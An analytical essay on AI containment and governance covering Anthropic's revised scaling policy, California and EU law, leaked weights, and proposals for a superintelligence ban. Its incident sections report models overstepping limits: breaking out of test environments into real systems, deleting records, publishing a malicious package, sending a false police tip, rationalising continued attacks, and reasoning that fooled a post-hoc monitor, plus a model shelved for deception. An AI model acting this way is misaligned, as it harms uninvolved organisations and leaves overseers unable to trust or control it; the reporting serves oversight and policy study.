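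Supporters of the change think the old promise was less firm than it looked. From the start, the policy had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not later abandon. A commenter on the post quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed", and argues that it would be odd to read this as depending on what other companies did.

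Williams and Freund, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

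Their objections are still serious. By pausing, a leading company would have shown governments that the danger was real, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release will not have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. If the obstacle is that nobody can act alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation.

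By the standard used for biology, most of the change was drift. Anthropic had learned that its tests were inconclusive and that it could not achieve some safeguards, but neither discovery made the models less dangerous. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules after several years of experiments without an accident, whereas Anthropic relaxed its rules while its models were approaching the thresholds. Drift can be the right decision, as it probably was with encryption, and a promise that Anthropic would have broken was not worth much. But outsiders can no longer point to a condition under which Anthropic must stop.

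In November 2026 critics made the same complaint more bluntly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, arranged a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the February decision. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so distrust of Anthropic is wide but there is little agreement about a remedy.

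### A threshold met by expectation

The charge about self-improving AI concerns a threshold that Anthropic had declared met on 10 November. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Because gains multiply, a baseline of ninefold improvement a year would become 81-fold.

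Version 3.0 measured this against progress between 2018 and 2024. Version 3.4 measures it against the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and against the rate it would expect without such help. If progress sped up in 2025 for other reasons, as Anthropic judges in its August report, the new baseline is higher and the threshold is harder to reach. The change makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect acceleration caused by AI, though Anthropic made it when it was very close to the threshold.

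*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows how close Anthropic came to the threshold of a twofold acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had seen the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

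Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expects from future models, and does not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. This is more cautious than waiting for a model to meet it, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in a share prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which the company has kept confidential to avoid helping competitors.

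Under the old policy, reaching such a threshold without adequate safeguards would have implied a pause. Under the new one, it commits Anthropic to goals that include exploratory security projects, more systematic alignment tests, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI will search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Companies, like laboratories that have had accidents, are more willing to report problems when the consequences of reporting are milder. The policy change probably made it easier for Anthropic to declare that it had reached the threshold, while making that declaration less consequential.

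Anthropic's public goals seem to influence the company even though they are not binding. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this goal as completed on 6 October, 12 weeks early, though the company both set the goal and judged whether it was met.

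### Models that companies have held back

The best example of the fourth step, holding a model back, is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

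A test found a fault and OpenAI gave up a launch because of it, which is how containment should work. The loss was limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A delay of a month or two also does not show what a company would do if the repair took years, the case the old Anthropic promise was meant to cover. The tests caught the fault only because the model misbehaved during testing.

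Anthropic also held models back, after dropping its promise to do so. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to secure the weights and improve alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on better models.

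Losing six weeks matters if, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also weakens Anthropic's February argument, since the company did slow down without waiting for its rivals. But Anthropic itself decides when it has made enough progress to end the slowdown, and nothing in its policy would have stopped it from carrying on.

Amodei argues that competition spreads good practice, a process he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take more interest in it. The quick spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports his argument. But so far, companies have mostly copied practices that take little time.

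### What the law now requires

California and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

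| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the weights |
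| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework that describes its thresholds, safeguards and protection of its weights, but lets the company decide what these are. A company can lower its own threshold if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause as it did. The law would probably catch a developer that quietly ignored its own rules, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. But a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to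 be fined.

Large developers must also send California summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous before any customer has access to it.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This restores something like the old promise to pause, now overseen by a regulator. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them, but it must give its framework and its reports on each model to the EU's AI Office, which can disagree. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

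A company's voluntary safety policy can differ from the one it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic, for example, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its statutory duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy is better known, but it may contain promises that no regulator enforces.

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get a licence before training a frontier model, whereas a laboratory needs government permission to handle select agents. The federal law that Amodei proposes would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would leave states free to be stricter in most areas. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI also called for democratic governments to set the rules. It objects to any single company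 deciding the pace.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), developers may then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A developer that declines can still release its model on schedule.

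## Failures of containment and reporting in AI so far

Containment of an AI model can fail in three ways. Someone can steal its weights or pass them on, someone can use it without permission on the computers where it runs, or the model can act outside the limits its developer set. Almost no thefts have been publicly recorded. Public reports of models acting outside their limits have increased quickly since July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began searching their logs and publishing what they found.

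### How these leaks differ from a laboratory escape

A thief can copy a model's weights exactly, at almost no cost, over a network from another country, whereas someone who steals a virus has to keep it alive and grow it. The owner still has the original weights, so a stocktake finds nothing missing. An outbreak can reveal a laboratory leak, as happened with SARS in Beijing, but someone who runs a stolen model in private may never cause anything that investigators could trace. Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can also work for hours towards a goal that lies outside its barriers.

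In other ways AI is easier to contain. A developer can record everything a model does and review it months later, whereas nobody can replay what happened in a laboratory. The developer can also cut off a user, or shut down every copy it runs, almost at once. Both advantages depend on the developer running the model, so they end when somebody else has the weights.

### Stolen and copied models

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a careful thief would copy the weights and keep quiet. In the known leaks, people passed on weights that they or their employers had received legitimately. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive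 blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither company could recall the file, though both models were weak by today's standards.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by training a new model on the existing model's answers. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Guarding the weights more closely does not prevent this, because competitors can get the answers through the service that the developer sells.

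### Unauthorised users

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties. The press revealed the breach the following year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, objected that a foreign state could have got in just as easily.

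The later cases involved the models themselves. Outsiders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos while a small group of companies was testing it. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which retells a Bloomberg report, attributes this to one outsider's access as a contractor, information exposed in a breach at another company, and a lucky guess. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes two simpler mistakes. OpenAI briefly let some customers choose unreleased models from a menu, and Anthropic exposed more than 500,000 lines of its source code for about three hours.

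These failures resemble the ordinary human errors behind most laboratory accidents. None is known to have released model weights, so the companies could still cut off access. But someone who knows what to ask may need only a few hours with a dangerous model to get the answers they want, and they would keep those answers after losing access.

### Models that acted outside their bounds

Most of the known unauthorised actions took place during tests. The table gives four cases from 2026 with very different delays.

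| When | What the model did | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator | About eight months |
| May | Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites | The *Wall Street Journal* approached Google | About four months |
| July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it | OpenAI came forward days after the announcement |
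| July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police | Anthropic found it in September and reported it in October | Nearly three months |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI then attributed it to a combination of models, one of them unreleased. According to DW, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

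OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, the one in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

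All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

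The UK AI Security Institute had a similar result in a test where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute routinely allowed internet access in such tests at the time, but it no longer does.

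The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed test environment, so stronger containment might have held them. Anthropic's partner needed only to check that the environment was sealed. In the British tests, the way out was open by design, which left little besides the model's own conduct to keep it within bounds.

### A first account that proved too kind

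On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that judgement, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless. It also conceded that in its July report it had trusted the model's own account of its beliefs too much.

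The same reasoning can mislead a safeguard. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Biological containment does not have this problem, because a virus cannot mislead a safeguard with a plausible explanation.

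In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the original incidents, Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on other people's servers, submitted forms it should not have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

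The false tip shows that even a harmless case can be slow to surface. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave none. Its instructions ruled out destructive submissions but did not forbid submitting forms.

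Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then. The site's records showed them that it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

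Anthropic judged that Claude had only been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but it was a spam filter at the other end, not Anthropic's own safeguards, that prevented any harm. Most of the delay passed before anyone noticed. A legal reporting deadline would have made little difference, because such deadlines usually start at discovery, as California's 15-day limit does. California's law also counts a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a company might not have to report that its weights were stolen.

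### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it added other layers. A classifier now monitors for attempts to break out of the environment or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards must isolate them from the internet by default, check the isolation before every test, and state what is off limits.

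Anthropic had been tightening security since April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But it had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. In October, after the false tip and the other milder cases came to light, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

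The repairs are sensible, and the company made them quickly once it knew of the problem. But it had not foreseen the combination of a real internet connection, a supposed simulation and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not reveal any sign of misbehaviour this severe, and that other gaps probably remain.

In the autumn, OpenAI was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to learn the extent of unauthorised activity by its agents, and had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026). Logs make such a search possible, but a developer with that much data may take months to find out what its models did.

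### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights chooses not to contain it. Users can run the model where the company cannot see them, remove its refusals, and keep it forever. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's use of such models is narrowing the gap with the United States.

The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag stays this short, a safeguard on a closed model can restrict an ability for only a few months before a similar one is available without the safeguard.

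A developer can try to make an open-weight model less dangerous before release by leaving harmful material out of its training data. This has an advantage over a classifier because the effect is built into the weights, but anyone with the weights and suitable data can train the missing skill back in.

Open weights also have supporters among the victims of AI attacks. After the July incident, Thomas Wolf, another co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that people under attack from a frontier model need models they can run and adapt themselves. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that he still thanked OpenAI for its openness. His argument works well for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find and repair flaws. It works less well for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute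 than a software patch.

### Who checks the companies

Outsiders can assess some promises from public documents alone. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments dating from 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than weak security, but the public could not tell whether those 11 companies had kept that commitment.

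An investigator with access inside the company can see more. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to staff, who may share confidential information with it. That permission matters because assessors depend on employees' willingness to talk. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

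An arrangement like this is a real improvement on a company assessing itself. But METR is a private organisation that works by agreement with the company it assesses, and it cannot suspend a model the way the CDC can suspend a laboratory's registration. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight laboratory Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's disclosures in October but thought they showed the need for credible third-party verification.

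Unreleased models are another gap. Most of the incidents happened during testing or internal use, so a rule that applies only at release would have missed them. In the Washington Examiner, Borelli proposes extending the federal order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally.

### Why there is no escape rate yet

No one can yet calculate a leak rate for AI models, as Klotz and Sylvester did for laboratory infections by dividing four infections by 2,044 laboratory-years. The count of AI leaks is incomplete because companies find them late and mostly choose what to disclose. Anthropic may feature prominently in the record because it publishes more, which is probably also why American laboratories feature prominently in lists of infections.

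The denominator is a bigger problem. A laboratory-year is a fairly stable unit, but a model may run as a handful of copies in one year and as millions in the next, and its maker may replace it after a few months. Counting runs instead gives very different rates. In the British tests, the model took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs among some 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 5,000 times the second, partly because the institute tested a single model with the internet switched on, and partly because the two counts used different definitions of a serious action. Neither rate describes ordinary use, since the models in both cases ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

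There are no confirmed thefts of weights from the leading closed models. Suppose that ten developers had each held such weights for three years without a theft. At the 95 per cent confidence level, those 30 developer-years would still be compatible with a yearly chance of theft of up to nearly 10 per cent for each developer, and even that limit assumes that every theft would have become known.

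## How a ban on more capable AI would work

Anyone who drafts a ban on more capable AI has to decide what it forbids, whom it binds, how inspectors would detect a breach, what would happen after a breach, and when the ban would end. Public appeals usually cover only what the ban forbids and when it would end, while a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers all five.

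### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a six-month pause, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

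The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) gives the full text of the statement in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

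The 2025 statement requires both of its exit conditions to be met, whereas the biologists' letter of 1974 required only one of two, and the biologists met the easier one within seven months. The 2025 statement also does not specify who would judge its conditions, or whether public buy-in would be shown by an opinion poll, a vote in a legislature or a referendum in every country. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures from people as different as Bannon and Prince Harry, but a government would have to settle these questions before passing a law.

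### A flat ban or a burden of proof

The signatories disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, thought it was only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Unlike a flat ban, a burden-of-proof rule makes the work unlawful only until the developer shows that it is safe, much as a drug company may not sell a medicine until a regulator accepts its evidence. The rule is therefore a strict form of containment, even if no developer could meet it at first. Critics of containment in AI often want a rule like this, because they object to companies setting and grading their own tests but would accept permits from an independent regulator.

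*What's in a Pause?* (Manheim, 2023) proposed that every country pass a law, taking effect in 2025, to ban the training or deployment of any system larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 without review by an international regulator that could reject it. The ban would have no set end date, but regulators would relax it for each type of system once safety experts agreed that the type was safe enough.

The 2025 statement mixes the two kinds of rule. Its first condition resembles a burden of proof, but it falls on the whole field rather than on one developer. Its second condition is public support, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would stay banned if the public did not want one.

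A burden-of-proof rule lets a careful developer go ahead without waiting for everyone else. But it relies on reviewers who can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and some models already recognise many of the tests that reviewers would use. A flat ban avoids this problem because reviewers wouldn't have to decide which models to approve.

### What MIRI's draft would forbid

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more detailed. It limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities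 before training it.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

MIRI's limit is low, at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because the draft restricts only new training. A technical body could allow training runs above the limit for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations.

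The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, let developers train them on scattered computers, or improve AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto a decision. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. They would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so they would not have to prove intent.

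Scher and colleagues suggest exit conditions that include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. They admit that the agreement might fail sooner, leaving leaders to choose between tolerating a rival's secret project and starting their own.

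### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China has its own growing chip industry, but inspectors could still record most new chips as they left a small number of factories.

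Existing chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues measure the size of clusters in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and estimate how easily inspectors could find clusters of each size.

| Chips in one data centre | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy, from the size of the building and its power use |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy for intelligence services |
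| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Possibly quite difficult |

The draft would nevertheless require governments to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. At half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

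Satellites will not find a cluster that small. Investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and the police. These methods work against a company hiding chips from its government, but not against a government hiding its own. In that case, the main protection would be inspections on demand and foreign intelligence. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, for more than a decade.

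Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can block training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Tamper-resistant controls inside the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but would probably take two to five years to develop.

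### How a compute limit erodes

Better algorithms weaken the limit every year. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three a year. If a dangerous model took 10²⁴ operations to train when the ban began, 16 hidden H100s would need two years to train it. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same chips would need 81 days two years into the ban, and nine days four years into it. A single discovery can also cut the number sharply. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

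The draft restricts research as well as chips because, without the research restrictions, inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Developers could also spread training across many sites. If a hundred hidden sites each had 16 H100s and could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Slow connections would make training take much longer, but better methods for distributed training would shorten it. The draft treats any chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

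Nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the draft only caps their further training at 10²³ operations. Sixteen hidden H100s would reach that cap in about 73 days, so someone could secretly break this rule much more easily than the rule on new models.

The capabilities of existing models have weakened the draft more than any other change since 2025. Scher and colleagues argued that governments had to act before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because inspectors would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to be a problem. By July 2026, according to METR's calculation, AI was almost doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. A government that adopted the draft today would therefore probably need the more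 intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

### Forbidden training and forbidden experiments

A compute limit is much clearer than the definitions biologists work under. Reviewers of gain-of-function research have to judge what counts as a "substantial risk", whereas an AI engineer can calculate how many operations a training run will take before it starts.

A compute limit counts operations, which are only a proxy for the hazard. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable system, so the limit becomes looser each year unless someone lowers it. The biological policy describes the harmful outcomes directly, so it still applies when techniques change. Lowering the compute limit to match better algorithms would apply new knowledge to the rule's original purpose rather than drift from it, although developers would see a rule that kept getting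 stricter.

The draft's restrictions on research reintroduce the vagueness, because they cover work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). That could include a faster way to multiply matrices, even if the mathematician who found it has no interest in AI, because training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. A definition this broad could stop a lot of harmless computer science, just as a broad definition in biology stopped tuberculosis studies.

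### A sudden jump after the pause

The main objections to a pause were already clear in September 2023, when writers on the Effective Altruism Forum debated one for a week. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argued that a pause on training would probably leave chipmakers free to improve their hardware. At the rate of the previous fifteen years, the computing power a given sum buys would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all that power immediately, and models might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct their faults.

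The usual reply is that the pause could be lifted in steps. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this, and thought that even a gradual end would leave developers with better hardware than they would otherwise have had at the same stage of AI development. MIRI's draft goes further. It restricts research on better chips and allows limits on how many chips factories make each year.

The size of the jump also matters. Researchers have estimated that the computing power behind frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year before any pause, so a sixteenfold jump would equal about two years of ordinary growth, and people would have had ten years to prepare for it. The real jump could be larger if investors saved money to spend when the pause ended, or if researchers kept improving algorithms during it.

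### The developers who would not stop

Belrose expected a pause in Western countries to drive research underground and abroad. The least cautious researchers would move to countries without a pause, or work for them remotely, and those governments would invest heavily to get ahead. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of the debate, adds that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

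Manheim accepted much of this. He thought a halt by one company or country would not be credible and would help the least responsible developers, so he wanted an agreement between governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

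Supporters and opponents therefore agree that a national ban would not be enough, but disagree about whether a global one is achievable. Belrose thought a global ban highly unlikely, because advanced AI would be far more useful than the chemical weapons that governments have agreed to give up. MIRI answers that leaders would give up even a very useful technology if they believed it had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. That is plausible, but it depends on persuading leaders in Washington and Beijing at about the same time.

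### Safety research without new models

Belrose also argued that safety researchers need capable models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and she thinks their theories from that period did little good and sometimes misled people. A pause would have limited researchers to GPT-4 or weaker models.

Manheim replied that nobody was proposing to withdraw current models or to stop safety research that did not involve building dangerous systems. This reply is stronger now than in 2023, because researchers could learn little from GPT-4 about AIs that break out of their test environments, whereas the models of 2026 have broken out of theirs. If development stopped today, researchers would have years of work to do on existing models.

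Part of the objection still holds, because some faults may appear only in more capable models, and researchers often need to train a large model to find out whether a new safety method works. MIRI's draft would allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but either of the two leading governments could block them. Many AI companies hope instead to have AI do the safety research, but a model that can solve the problem may already be dangerous. Scher and colleagues think this plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

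### Intrusive enforcement

Belrose would oppose a global pause even if governments could agree on one, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. MIRI's draft gives some support to this worry. It would let officials interview AI researchers, track where they work and inspect private data centres, and it would put the two most powerful governments in charge.

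Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of some nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and shared control would limit abuse. The nuclear comparison works well for data centres but less well for research restrictions, because much AI research needs only a laptop.

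### A pause that never ends

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) divides moratoria on technology into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. Barnett put the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research in the first group, and worried that an AI pause would become an indefinite ban.

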